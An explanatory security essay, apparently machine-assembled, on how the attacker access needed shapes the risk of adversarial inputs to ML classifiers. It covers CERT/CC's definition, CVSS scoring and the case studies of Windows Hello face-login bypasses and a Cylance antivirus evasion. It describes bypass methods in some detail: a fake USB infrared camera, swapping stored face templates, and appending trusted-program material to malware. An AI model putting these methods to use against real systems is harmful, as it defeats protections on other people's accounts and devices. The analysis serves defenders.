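# How to weigh the risk of adversarial inputs when the attacker needs access first

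## What a misreading is, what access it needs, and how the two make a risk

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as whether a face belongs to the laptop's owner or whether an attachment is malware. Engineers now usually build one by fitting a machine-learning model to a large set of labelled examples, then use it to label new inputs. An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately built or altered so that the classifier gives the wrong answer. The wrong answer is a misreading, and researchers call the attack evasion. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces demonstrations against spam filters to 2004 and an effective general method against neural networks to 2013.

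Most published demonstrations start with an attacker who can already give the model an input. Outside the laboratory, the attacker must first gain that ability by stealing a laptop, logging in to an account or reaching the right part of a network. Separate access is anything of this kind that the attacker must obtain before a misreading is possible. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) observed that machine learning exploits tend to leave out real obstacles such as gaining access, varied lighting and redundant sensors, and that they had so far caused less disruption in the world than laboratory results suggested. How much the need for access lowers the risk varies widely between systems and depends mostly on what the attacker could do with that access without a misreading.

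### The CERT/CC definition

In March 2020 CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published vulnerability note VU#425163 about gradient descent, a training method that much of the industry uses. Vulnerability notes normally concern a product with a vendor who can patch it. CERT/CC notified no vendors about this one because the problem wasn't specific to any of them.

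The definition runs as follows. Let *x* be an input written as a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel, say) and *y* its label. Training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss, a measure of how wrong the network *f*(θ, *x*) is about *y*, as small as possible. Finding the true minimum is often computationally out of reach, so engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which nudges the parameters again and again in the direction that lowers the loss, and settle for a good-enough set θ̂. For the fitted network an attacker can then find a second input *x′* such that:

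distance(*x*, *x′*) < ε, while *f*(θ̂, *x*) has the label *y* and *f*(θ̂, *x′*) has a different label *y′*

CERT/CC calls ε "arbitrary", which is best read as meaning that somebody sets the limit beforehand, usually so small that a person would see no difference between the two inputs. The word is too strong if it means "however small", because when a network's scores vary continuously, every firmly labelled *x* has some neighbourhood in which the label does not change.

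CERT/CC says little about access. It notes that the kind or amount of interaction an attacker needs "is not always clear" and that some attacks succeed with only minor or indirect contact, but that more access generally reduces the effort required. In the cases it knew of, that effort ranged from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time.

CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution but recommended using two remedies together. The first is adversarial training and testing, which means adding adversarial inputs to the training examples and then attacking the finished model with known methods. This makes an attack significantly harder but doesn't guarantee protection. The second is standard defence in depth, which means putting layers of ordinary protection around the model, as for any other software. Five years later, NIST still counted adversarial training among the most promising defences,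 but reported that it reduces accuracy.

The severity table at the end of the note has dashes in place of ratings. Nobody filled it in, so its base score of 0 doesn't mean the severity is low. The ratings are probably missing because, as CERT/CC wrote in the same note, the impact varies widely with the model's purpose and the systems around it.

The small distance ε matters less to a risk assessment than its place in the definition suggests. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), which shares three authors with the note, points out that computer permissions are often all or nothing. An attacker who can write to a file can change all of it, so there is little reason to expect the change to be too small to see. Researchers like the limit because it makes the mathematics tractable. It matters in practice when something else in the system imposes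 it, such as a guard who would notice a strange picture.

The standard catalogue entry for this weakness sets no such limit. GCVE's *CWE-1039* page, in a public vulnerability database, defines it as covering inputs "modified or constructed" so that an automated recogniser detects the wrong concept. The page lists only six vulnerabilities under the entry, the newest from April 2025. That is very few compared with the amount of research on the subject, which suggests that people rarely report misreadings as product flaws. We can infer little from the count about how often attackers cause them.

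### Replayed inputs and tampered models

Two other attacks often go by the same name, and each calls for a different defence.

Suppose an attacker plays a recording of the owner's face to the login software. The classifier correctly identifies the owner's face, but the system fails because it doesn't check whether the picture has just come from the camera. The attacker might show the recording to the camera on a screen, or use input injection to feed it directly into the path between sensor and classifier. Injection is a way to deliver an input, which can be a genuine recording or an altered image. A robust model, meaning one trained to keep giving right answers on adversarial inputs, doesn't help against the genuine recording, because the classifier already identifies the face correctly.

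The other attack changes the model, its training data or the stored data it relies on, and leaves the input alone. If someone replaces the owner's stored face template with their own, they can then log in with an unaltered face. NIST distinguishes the attacks by stage, with poisoning corrupting a model during training and evasion working on a model already in use. Microsoft (2023) made a similar distinction when it extended its severity ratings to AI. Its "inference manipulation" category covers attacks on individual answers that do not modify the model, while a change to the model's weights after training counts as tampering, a much older category.

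Usage in the literature is looser than this. NIST itself lists masks, deepfakes and photographs of other people as real-world evasion when they are presented to an identity check. A reported number of "evasion attempts" may therefore include few inputs of the kind CERT/CC defined, and adversarial training might not have stopped the rest.

### Access to prepare and access to deliver

NIST lists six attacker capabilities. Four concern training or tampering: control of the training data, its labels, the model, and the source code. An adversarial input requires the fifth, control of the data that reaches the working model. The sixth, the ability to send queries, often helps the attacker build the input.

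| Kind of access | What it lets the attacker do | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Physical possession | Handle the device, show things to its sensor, plug things into it | Delivery |
| User account | Log in and submit inputs as one ordinary user | Delivery, sometimes preparation |
| Administrator rights | Change settings, software and stored data | Delivery, and much else |
| Application or query access | Send inputs to the model and see its answers | Both |
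| Network position | Read or alter data on its way to the classifier | Delivery |
| An owned copy | Test inputs at leisure on the same product or a stand-in | Preparation |

Preparation access lets an attacker study the model and build the input. Delivery access lets them put the finished input in front of the victim's classifier. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE still updates, makes a similar distinction, noting that adversaries may use different levels of access to stage an attack and to carry it out. Delivery can require very little access. Under MITRE's *Physical Environment Access* entry, if a model takes its data from the real world, the attacker needs only to reach the place where the sensor collects it, which for a street-facing camera is the street.

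The amount of preparation access determines how well the attacker knows the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and see outputs, but this can still be enough. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also build the input against a substitute model and then use it on the target, because inputs that fool one model often fool another trained for the same task. Spring and colleagues add that, in special cases, carefully chosen queries let an attacker recreate the model itself to machine precision, which gives them full access.

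Once an attacker has a copy of the model, the defender can't see the attacker preparing. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) warned in guidance for Microsoft's engineers that someone who extracts a copy of a model can develop new attacks against the live one entirely offline. MITRE likewise describes offline staging as difficult to mitigate. The sentence "the attacker needs access to the device" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that the attacker must buy a laptop of the same type, which costs a few hundred dollars and hardly lowers the risk, or that the attacker must hold the victim's own laptop, which may lower the risk a great deal.

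### The airtight hatchway

Security teams have long dismissed reports that assume the attacker already has too much access. Raymond Chen, a Microsoft engineer who has worked on Windows for more than thirty years, collects such reports on his blog under the title *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*, a line from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. In a July 2026 post under that title, he described a report that an attacker could switch off two Windows security features by editing certain settings. The claim was true, but only an administrator can edit those settings, and they exist so that administrators can set the policy. Chen compared the complaint to calling a door lock insecure because it opens from the inside.

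Chen's post of January 2024 describes an earlier case, in which the reporter took over a program by overwriting a value in its memory, in a demonstration that began by obtaining total control of that program. When Chen objected, the reporter explained that this first step stood in for some other flaw that would let an attacker write to memory. Chen answered that the other flaw would then be the vulnerability, since it is the one that lets the attacker in. In the comments, a reader named Simon Farnsworth described the general pattern. An attacker has permission to do something that a component cannot do unless someone with that permission modifies it. The attacker modifies the component and then reports a vulnerability in it.

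Much the same pattern applies to classifiers. Suppose a mail administrator who can release any message from quarantine crafts one that fools the spam filter. The message arrives, but the administrator could have released it anyway. The filter did misread the message, but no security boundary was crossed, meaning a line between levels of permission that a system is meant to enforce.

*Reporting on what you could do once you get to the other side*, an undated post in the same series, responds to a reporter who argued that administrator rights are easy to get, since nearly all malware obtains them as one of its first steps. The post answers that this changes nothing about the component, because an administrator could do the harm directly and routing it through the component is "just adding style points". That seems right as a rule for deciding which code to fix, but it doesn't measure danger.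 If attackers really do become administrators easily, the organisation has a serious problem that a better classifier would not solve.

Microsoft's published criteria for Windows security updates apply the same reasoning. The company asks whether a flaw violates the goal of a security boundary or a security feature, and then whether it is severe enough to warrant an update. Microsoft explicitly does not treat the step from administrator to the ordinary Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, as a security boundary, because administrators can already turn off protections and remove updates.

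### Where that argument fails

Chen's argument holds only if the access already allows the same harm, and often it allows much less. Someone who finds a locked laptop on a train can do little more than sell the hardware unless they can get past the lock. An ordinary account on a shared service lets a person act only as that user. If the misreading of a crafted input lets them act as someone else, they have crossed a boundary, even if they obtained the account legitimately.

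Microsoft's severity scheme for AI is based on this difference, so it can treat the same technique in three ways. If an altered input lets an attacker steal another user's data or take privileged actions in that user's name, Microsoft rates it as critical when the victim doesn't have to do anything and as important when the victim has to click. If the attacker can only influence the output, Microsoft treats it as a content issue and assesses it separately.

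The argument also fails when the classifier exists to stop people who already have access. A malware detector examines files that an attacker has managed to send, and a fraud model checks the activity of customers who have logged in. The condition that "the attacker must first be able to submit a file" is met whenever such a detector is in normal use. CERT/CC made this point about security tools, which are built to deal with adversarial inputs. The Windows criteria contain comparable cases. Microsoft promises to fix serious flaws in BitLocker, its disk encryption, which exists to protect data from someone holding a switched-off machine, and in Windows Hello, its biometric login, whose stated goal is to prevent an attacker from impersonating a user. Needing the device first is therefore not enough reason to dismiss an attack on either one.

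Even administrator rights have limits. Being the administrator of one computer does not give someone control of the outside services its users sign in to. Vendors also change the limits. Since October 2024, Microsoft's criteria have confined the administrator exception to the ordinary kernel, which implies that the separate "secure kernel" is meant to be protected from administrators too. An assessor therefore has to look up what a given right permits on a given system.

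### A working formula

These considerations fit into one product:

risk = chance of access × chance of misreading given access × (harm with the misreading − harm the access alone allows)

The term in brackets is the added gain, which is what the misreading gives an attacker beyond what the access alone allows. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of getting delivery access in any year, and the input then works 60% of the time. The resulting harm is 100,000 in some currency, of which access alone would allow 90,000. The added gain is therefore 10,000, and the risk is 0.02 × 0.6 × 10,000 = 120 a year. If access alone allows nothing, the same attack on the same model has an added gain of the full 100,000 and a risk of 1,200 a year.

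The 120 is only the classifier's share of the expected loss in the first case. An attacker who gets in there can also do 90,000 of harm whether or not the input works, which adds an expected loss of 1,800 a year. A perfect classifier would therefore save 120 out of 1,920, while halving the chance of access would save 960. In the second case, a perfect classifier would save all 1,200, and halving the chance of access would save 600. The same budget should therefore go to restricting access in the first case and improving the classifier in the second.

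The chance of access covers only delivery access. Preparation access affects the second factor, because an attacker who owns a copy of the classifier can test inputs on it, discard those that fail and deliver one that works. If anyone can use the classifier, the chance of access is close to 1, and the figure to estimate is the number of attempts a year. The harm to subtract in the bracket is the harm this particular access permits without a misreading. For Chen's administrator the bracket is zero, so the product is zero however easy the rights are to obtain.

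Concealment also belongs in the bracket, though someone reading the hatchway argument quickly can miss this. An attacker who fools a classifier may leave what looks like a normal decision, while an administrator who overrules a decision may leave a record of it. MITRE notes that after some attacks business processes "can look fine" although the adversary has altered them. Harm that goes unnoticed for months can be worse than harm found the next morning.

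### Three groups of controls, and the access metrics in CVSS

Robust training works on the model itself and lowers the second factor, while ordinary security controls can lower all three. Controls before the model block access. They include device locks, strong login, separate networks, accounts with no more rights than their users need, and query limits, though these limits don't stop an attacker who has their own copy of the model. Controls around the model check where the input came from, for example whether an image came from the built-in camera and whether anyone has changed it since. Controls after the model limit the harm a wrong answer can cause, for example by requiring a second proof of identity before a large payment or by sending doubtful cases to a person.

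Spring and colleagues class such measures as mitigations, which make a flaw harder to exploit or less damaging, rather than fixes, which remove it. Administrators have long kept Windows file sharing off the public internet for this reason, without repairing the file-sharing software. In 2020, Spring and colleagues knew of no public discussion of how to shield a machine-learning system in the same way. Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) argued that existing software security practices carry over and that relying too heavily on academic defences for the model oversimplifies the problem. CSET reached a similar position, arguing that patches for these flaws often close the hole only partly and have significant drawbacks, so defenders need to rely more on mitigations.

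The score that CERT/CC left blank is from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. A US non-profit called FIRST owns CVSS, and the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, labels scores from 4.0 to 6.9 as medium. Several of the base metrics cover access, and Rapid7 (2023), a security company, lists their values in version 4. Attack vector is where the attacker must be: anywhere on the network, on an adjacent network, on the machine itself, or physically present. Attack complexity is low or high, depending on the protections an attacker must get past. Privileges required is none, low or high, depending on the rights an attacker needs before the attempt. Version 4 adds attack requirements, which is none or present, for other conditions that must hold for the attack to succeed. Version 3.1 had included these in attack complexity, according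 to *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. None of the four metrics has a value for an attacker who rehearsed on a bought copy. Spring and colleagues tried to score VU#425163 under version 3.1. They assumed an attack over the network, with low complexity and no privileges, because some system somewhere would allow each of these. They got the maximum, 10.0, which they called "probably not a reasonable CVSS score". An algorithm has no login and no place on a network, so the access metrics have meaning only when someone scores a particular product in a particular setting.

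## Face login on a Windows laptop, attacked from outside and by an administrator

Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for logging in without a password, is specific enough for an assessor to score. It launched in 2015 and accepts a PIN, a fingerprint or a face. Researchers have bypassed the face login in two ways. In 2021 a team at the security company CyberArk plugged a false camera into a laptop, which required physical access to it. In 2025 two researchers at ERNW, a German security company, changed a laptop's record of whose face belongs to which account, an attack that requires administrator rights. Both attacks let the wrong person log in without altering an image to fool the face matcher.

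When a user enrols, Windows reduces their face to a set of numbers, called a template, and stores it with an identifier for their account. At login, the matcher compares a new picture with the stored templates and, if one matches, returns the identifier stored with it. In Windows Hello for Business, the version for organisations, the matcher's result unlocks a private key protected by a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The laptop signs a message with the key, and the organisation's user directory (Active Directory, or its cloud counterpart Entra ID) lets the user in. According to ERNW's *Windows Hello for Business* (2025), newer Windows features rely on the same check, including Personal Data Encryption and Recall, which keeps a searchable history of the screen.

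The face match only determines whether Windows may use the key, which is not derived from the face. An attacker who can produce a positive match result therefore doesn't need to extract the key from the chip.

### A genuine picture from a false camera

*Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery* (Tsarfati, 2023) describes how a CyberArk team defeated Windows face login in 2021. Face-login cameras have a colour sensor and an infrared one, but the team found that Windows Hello used only the infrared picture. They confirmed this with a USB device they had built to imitate a compatible camera, which sent colour frames of the cartoon character SpongeBob alongside infrared frames of the enrolled person. USB devices identify themselves, and the USB standard gives a computer no way to check, so Windows accepted the device as a camera and the infrared frames as the user's face.

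This attack injects a genuine picture as input, not a subtly altered *x′* of the kind in CERT/CC's definition. The matcher identified the face correctly. The only error was that Windows treated the match as proof that the person was sitting in front of the laptop.

A later Windows Hello flaw, CVE-2025-26644, sounds more like an adversarial input. Its entry in Rapid7's *Microsoft Windows* (2025) lists the cause as "inadequate detection or handling of adversarial input perturbations", which is the standard catalogue's wording for the weakness. The Rapid7 entry doesn't describe the input, which could have been a finely altered image or something much cruder.

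Microsoft set out four prerequisites for CyberArk's attack in Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466*:

1. The user has already enrolled in face login.
2. The attacker has physical access to the victim's device.
3. The attacker has digital copies of infrared images of the victim.
4. The attacker makes a USB camera that imitates a genuine Windows Hello camera, plugs it into the victim's device and streams the images.

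Of the four conditions, only physical access to the device is delivery access. Enrolment depends on the victim, and the attacker can get the images and build the camera beforehand, testing it on their own laptop. An assessor who gives each condition a small probability and multiplies the four will probably get too low a figure, because someone who has taken the trouble to photograph a particular person in infrared is likely to have a plan for getting that person's laptop.

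The attack has an unusual requirement, an infrared image of the victim, which few people have even of themselves. Tsarfati suggested that an attacker could place an infrared camera somewhere the victim passes, such as a lift, or use more advanced equipment from across a street. An attacker might also convert an ordinary colour photograph. He called this extremely difficult but believed it possible, though his team hadn't tested it enough to be sure. If conversion became easy, a picture from a company website would be enough, and the need for an infrared image would hardly lower the risk.

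CyberArk had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Tsarfati thought a motivated attacker might use it against a scientist, journalist, activist or employee with valuable rights, and those seem to be the people who should worry. A thief who takes a laptop from a train seat has neither the camera nor the picture, and usually doesn't know whose face to look for. The need for access greatly lowers the risk for an ordinary owner, but mostly just adds work and delay for an attacker who has already chosen a target.

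The added gain from fooling the face login depends on whether the disk is encrypted. If it isn't, a thief can remove the drive and read the files without logging in, so the replayed image mainly adds access to the owner's online and work accounts. With the common form of encryption, the TPM releases the disk key when the laptop starts, so only the login screen keeps the thief from the files. Encryption therefore raises the added gain from fooling the login, even though it greatly lowers the total expected loss. An assessor who looked only at the classifier's share of that loss could wrongly conclude that encryption had increased the risk.

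### What Microsoft fixed

CyberArk reported the flaw on 23 March 2021, and Microsoft released a fix on 13 July. The update restricts face login to trusted cameras. For people who enrol after installing it, the trusted camera is the one they enrol with. People who enrolled earlier must enter their PIN once. Microsoft also offered a setting that blocks all external cameras from face login but leaves them available for video calls.

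CyberArk considered this only a partial fix. In an addendum of 4 August 2021, Tsarfati wrote that an attacker could still get in by duplicating an external camera that the laptop already trusted. The attacker must now know which external camera the victim uses and copy that one. Microsoft recommended the optional setting to people who travel with a laptop and also use an external camera, but considered it unnecessary for those who use only a built-in camera. Face login still works on machines without the update, so their owners get no reminder that the old attack still applies to them.

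### The score of 5.7, step by step

Microsoft rated the flaw "Important", the second of its four severity levels, and judged exploitation "less likely". The full rating in Microsoft's *Windows Hello Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2021) is a CVSS version 3.0 vector, a string of abbreviations that records one value for each metric. Spelled out, the attacker must be physically present, the attack is complex, and it needs no privileges and no action by the user. The effect stays within the same scope of authority. The loss of confidentiality and of integrity is high, and there is no loss of availability. CVSS assigns a number to each value. High loss is 0.56 and no loss is 0, which gives the impact:

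impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0)] = 6.42 × 0.8064 = 5.18

Physical presence is 0.20, high complexity 0.44, and the absence of required privileges and of user interaction 0.85 each:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.52

Adding 5.18 and 0.52 and rounding up to one decimal place gives a base score of 5.7. Microsoft also gives a temporal score of 5.0, which accounts for the official fix and the lack of proven exploit code.

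Now suppose that an attacker could do the same thing over the internet. Only the attack vector changes, from 0.20 to 0.85:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22, and 5.18 + 2.22 = 7.4

Requiring the attacker to hold the laptop lowers the score by 1.7 points, from high to medium. This condition rules out nearly every attacker in the world, but the score falls only modestly because CVSS adds exploitability to impact, whereas expected loss multiplies chance by harm. Exploitability falls by a factor of 4.25, but impact stays at 5.18. Even if every access metric had the value hardest for the attacker, a flaw with this impact and unchanged scope would score 5.3.

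The CVSS calculation leaves out several things that affect the risk. The "physical" category doesn't reflect how often people in a given organisation lose laptops. CVSS counts the need for an infrared picture and a custom camera only as "high complexity", which would still score 0.44 if one of them became easy to get. Confidentiality loss stays high whether or not the thief could have read the disk anyway, because CVSS subtracts nothing for what the access alone allows.

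Requiring privileges lowers the score, just as requiring the attacker to be nearby does. STAR Labs' *Windows Hello* (2025) lists another bypass, CVE-2025-26635, which works over a network with low complexity but requires high privileges. It scores 6.5. If it required no privileges and everything else were the same, it would score 9.1, so the reduction is 2.6 points, larger than the one for distance. Whether the score should be reduced at all depends on what those privileges already permit.

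### Stored faces that an administrator can change

ERNW studied how Windows protects the stored templates as part of "Windows Dissected", a project in which it analyses security-critical components of Windows with funding from the BSI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. *The Face Swap*, an instalment of ERNW's *Windows Hello for Business* series, explains the weakness. Windows encrypts the templates, but it has to decrypt them without a typed secret whenever somebody sits down in front of the camera. Everything needed for decryption must therefore already be on the machine, where an administrator can reach it. The same goes for the checksum meant to reveal changes to the file.

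In ERNW's demonstration, two people had enrolled their faces on one laptop. One was a local administrator and the other was a user of the organisation's domain, the group of accounts and computers managed through one directory. The researchers swapped the account identifiers beside the two face templates. Each person's face then opened the other's account.

In August 2025, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, the ERNW researchers Baptiste David and Tillmann Oßwald extended the attack. TechSpot reported that one of them enrolled on a separate laptop, extracted his template and planted it on the victim's machine. Oßwald said "we're no longer limited to swapping identifiers", which means the attacker no longer needs to have enrolled on the victim's machine.

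This attack tampers with stored data, and the matcher still works correctly. Only the account recorded beside the template is wrong, so a more accurate matcher would, if anything, let the attacker in more reliably.

Biometric Update's *Security researchers find biometrics vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business* mentioned storing the biometric data in the TPM as a potential fix. ERNW had considered this and thought it would gain little. The TPM has limited memory, and Windows would still have to fetch the templates without supplying a secret, so an administrator could fetch them too. Encrypting the templates under a key in the TPM solves the memory problem but not the access problem. According to ERNW, Microsoft could solve both by making the user's biometrics part of the key, as it already does with the PIN, but for faces that would mean a massive overhaul of the design.

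### What the administrator gains

Chen's hatchway argument seems to show that none of this is a security vulnerability, because an administrator has changed a file that administrators can change. The argument is largely right on the laptop itself, where an administrator can already install software, record what other people type and open most of their files.

Attacking face login can give a laptop's administrator access beyond that laptop. In *Windows Hello for Business*, slides for the TROOPERS security conference, David and Oßwald (2025) write, "Local administrator to domain user is still a threat". An organisation may make a developer or a support contractor the administrator of one machine without giving them any rights over the mail server or other people's files. If the finance director has enrolled on that machine, the contractor can sign in as the director, and the logs will show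 the director's name. In the worst case David and Oßwald describe, the other user is a domain administrator, and the attacker gains control of the whole domain.

The attack works only against people who have set up Windows Hello on that particular machine, because the face unlocks a key that belongs to that machine, and a planted template can't produce one.

A defender of the hatchway argument can reasonably reply that administrators have other ways to impersonate a domain user. Tsarfati mentioned earlier research by Benjamin Delpy and Dirk-Jan Mollema showing how to extract sign-in tokens from a Windows machine and use them to take over the target's Microsoft account. Where that works, most of the harm comes from the administrator's access, and the template attack adds less. It still adds some, because a planted template can keep working after a token would have expired, until somebody notices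 or removes it. The attacker can also use it while the victim is away.

The added gain therefore depends heavily on who shares the machine. If a laptop's only user is also its administrator, that person gains nothing by changing its face templates. Malware with administrator rights on that laptop can already act as the owner once the owner logs in. A planted face would let the attacker sign in at other times and perhaps pass the fresh checks that Recall and similar features require, but somebody would presumably have to sit in front of the camera. On a shared meeting-room computer where a domain administrator once enrolled to fix something, the attacker could gain access to everything the organisation has. Thomson's article for The Register, *German security researchers say ‘Windows Hell No’ to Microsoft biometrics for biz*, reported that ERNW had found a "critical flaw", a description that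 fits the shared computer much better than the single-user laptop.

Microsoft's published criteria support both sides, since they make an exception for administrators but commit Microsoft to fixing serious flaws in Windows Hello. CVSS version 3 addresses the same dispute with a metric called scope, which an assessor marks as changed if a flaw in one component harms something under a different authority. Suppose an assessor rates the template attack as local and simple, with high privileges required and the same high losses as before. The score is 6.0 if scope is unchanged, and 7.9 if the assessor decides that the domain is a separate authority. The assessor therefore has to decide whether the attack crosses a security boundary before calculating the score.

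ERNW disclosed the attack to Microsoft but said it didn't expect a fix, because Microsoft hadn't resolved similar issues in the past and already offered a way to prevent this one. On 11 August 2026, Microsoft published an entry titled *Windows Hello Tampering Vulnerability*. The title would fit an attack of this kind, but it isn't enough to show that the entry refers to ERNW's attack.

### How Enhanced Sign-in Security works, and who has it

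Microsoft's existing remedy is Enhanced Sign-in Security, available on machines with suitable hardware. It relies on a hypervisor, software that runs beneath Windows and controls which programs can reach which parts of memory. According to Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security*, the face matcher runs in a protected area of memory that the rest of Windows can't enter. The hypervisor lets the camera write its pictures straight into that area. The matcher also creates the templates there and encrypts them with keys that exist only in that area before storing them on disk. When a face matches, the protected software authorises use of the login key through a secure channel to the TPM.

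Enhanced Sign-in Security counters both attacks. A false USB camera can't reach the protected memory, and the feature doesn't support external cameras. An administrator of ordinary Windows can still reach the template file but can no longer decrypt it or write a convincing new one. Biometric Update also reported that the feature blocks ERNW's attack.

But many machines lack it. The manufacturer has to supply a compatible infrared camera, drivers and firmware, and only certain chipsets qualify. David and Oßwald observed in June 2025 that new ThinkPads with AMD processors did not have it, and Oßwald told The Register that PCs without Intel chips may have no secure camera sensor. *Need to Know*, an undated article on the Windows news site Thurrott.com, said manufacturers fitted the parts only to select premium laptops because of the extra cost. Microsoft has since switched the feature on by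 default in all Copilot+ PCs, its category of machines built to run AI locally, although some of those have no suitable built-in sensor.

Users can also turn off Enhanced Sign-in Security, usually to use an external camera. Someone who works at a monitor with the laptop lid closed has to either turn it off or open the lid to log in by face. Windows Central's *Windows Hello vs Enhanced Sign-in Security* says Microsoft hasn't explained why external cameras remain unsupported, and suggests that the reason is the risk of attack over USB. External fingerprint readers can qualify, because they match the finger inside the reader and carry a Microsoft certificate that Windows can verify. CyberArk's Tsarfati argued for something similar in 2021, saying that the computer should validate a biometric device before trusting it. Microsoft's *Using third-party fingerprint readers and cameras with Windows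 Hello* mentions that an organisation can forbid external devices, which takes the choice away from the user.

Shared machines are a weak point because the setting applies to the whole computer, and Microsoft warns that on a device with several users "the lowest Windows Hello security posture applies". An attacker also gains most from swapping templates on these machines. Microsoft says that moving a machine to the protected mode deletes the old enrolments and their credentials. An organisation that relies on the feature to contain its own administrators should find out what happens to protected enrolments when somebody switches the mode off, because Microsoft doesn't explain this.

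### The German report of July 2026

The BSI published the full analysis in July 2026. It is 170 pages long, according to ERNW's *Windows Hello for Business full report has been released* (2026). The researchers used Windows 10 Enterprise LTSC 2021, an edition for organisations that want few changes, and focused on face login. Biometric Update's *BSI analysis exposes limits of Windows Hello biometrics* confirms the main finding that, without Enhanced Sign-in Security, the TPM protects the key but not the decision to let somebody use it.

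The report also describes two tests that come closer to a real misreading. In one, a person enrolled while wearing a scarf, glasses and a hood, and a different person wearing the same things was then able to log in. The matcher accepted the wrong face, probably because the enrolment picture showed so little of the right one. In the other, the researchers enrolled a mask in place of a face and logged in with another mask of the same person. Both results depend on what happened at enrolment, so an attacker would need to be present then or find a user who had enrolled carelessly. Supervised enrolment should remove most of that risk with little effort.

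A successful login has also become more valuable. Microsoft announced in *Windows Hello for Business and macOS Platform SSO as standalone MFA factors* (August 2026) that, from October, Entra ID would accept Windows Hello for Business by itself as multifactor authentication in supported cases. The laptop counts as one factor and the face or PIN as the other, so an administrator who has planted a template on the laptop controls both.

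### Which control stops which attack

| Control | Where it acts | Replayed infrared image | Changed template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping hold of the laptop | Before the model | Stops it | Little effect on an administrator who already uses the machine |
| Few local administrators | Before | No effect | Stops it for everyone without those rights |
| Trusted cameras only (July 2021 update) | Around | Stops it unless the attacker copies a trusted external camera | No effect |
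| No external cameras for face login | Around | Stops it | No effect |
| Enhanced Sign-in Security, while on | Around | Stops it | Stops it |
| Alerts when other software opens the template file | Around | No effect | Can reveal it |
| One enrolled person per machine | After | No effect | Leaves the attacker nobody else to become |
| A further proof from outside the laptop for sensitive actions | After | Limits the harm | Limits the harm |
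| A more robust face matcher | The model itself | No effect | No effect |

For most organisations, the easiest of these to adopt is probably the rule of one person per machine. David and Oßwald recommended it "in any case", whether or not the hardware supports the protected mode, and the BSI gives the same advice. The rule is no burden on personal laptops, but it is awkward on a hospital ward or a factory floor, where people share computers for good reasons.

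ap Verlag's *Projekt »Windows seziert«: BSI veröffentlicht Sicherheitsanalysen von Windows Hello for Business* lists the BSI's other recommendations as turning on Enhanced Sign-in Security, using a TPM with protection against repeated guessing, and encrypting the disk. If everything needed to open the template file is on an unencrypted drive, a thief could in principle change the file from another computer. Possession of the laptop would then be as good as administrator rights, which this comparison treats as a separate kind of access.

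Another option on a machine without Enhanced Sign-in Security is to turn off face login. David and Oßwald suggested considering a PIN alone, and Belfiore (2026), in *Le gouvernement allemand a fait du reverse engineering sur Windows Hello*, reported the BSI's conclusion that a long PIN can be safer than unprotected biometrics. The machine doesn't hold the PIN, so an administrator can't replace it by editing a record.

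The weakness of PINs is that people choose short ones, and Windows compensates by having the TPM block repeated guesses. In November 2026, Ofonagoro's *Windows Hello and BitLocker PIN Lockout Bypass* (2026) reported that researchers from the Technical University of Berlin had defeated this lockout on select PCs they had physical access to. According to WinFuture's *TU Berlin* (2026), they inserted a chip that circumvents the TPM's protection. A six-digit PIN has a million possible values, which is plenty when a thief gets only a few guesses but very few when a machine can try them all. The university's announcement, TU Berlin's *Windows-Sicherheit* (2026), recommends longer PINs, since each extra digit multiplies the number of possible values by ten.

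## A malware detector and a mail filter whose models could be studied in advance

An attacker who wants to get past Windows face login needs the victim's laptop or administrator rights on it. Malware detectors and mail filters can be attacked without such access, because they normally process input from strangers. In 2019, two teams of security researchers each studied a commercial product of this kind, then built inputs that it misclassified. The first team downloaded CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product from the BlackBerry subsidiary Cylance, and reverse-engineered its model. The second had no copy of Proofpoint's mail filter, so it trained its own using scores that the filter exposed.

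### One week with an antivirus product on open sale

Older antivirus software mainly looks for signatures, which are recognisable traces of known malware. Cylance instead relied on a classifier. The software turned each program file into 7,000 numbers and ran them through a neural network to produce a score between −1000 (most malicious) and +1000 (most harmless). A second mechanism could overrule the network for a few dozen families of programs that Cylance had listed as trusted or malicious. Such a model was attractive because it could recognise malware nobody had seen before and could work for years without an update.

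Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, two researchers who called themselves "not AI experts", came across the list of trusted programs. They suspected that Cylance had also retrained the main network to accept those programs, which would have biased it towards any file containing the same material. When they added material from one such program to malicious files, the scores changed from strongly malicious to strongly harmless. The score for Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords, went from −852 to +999. The change didn't have to be small, because people don't usually read through a program file before running it.

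The method worked on all ten of the top malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The ten successes are weak evidence that the method almost always works, because a method with a true success rate of 75% would still succeed on all ten about one time in eighteen. The larger sample is more informative, though accounts of the rate differ. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives about 85% and adds that Cylance's internal testing found 50%.

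An attacker with a copy of the product can test each file before sending it, so the disagreement matters less than it seems. At a 50% success rate, an attacker who prepares four unrelated files has a 94% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.5⁴), and can tell which by testing. CERT/CC likewise concluded that the attack would take little effort on either figure.

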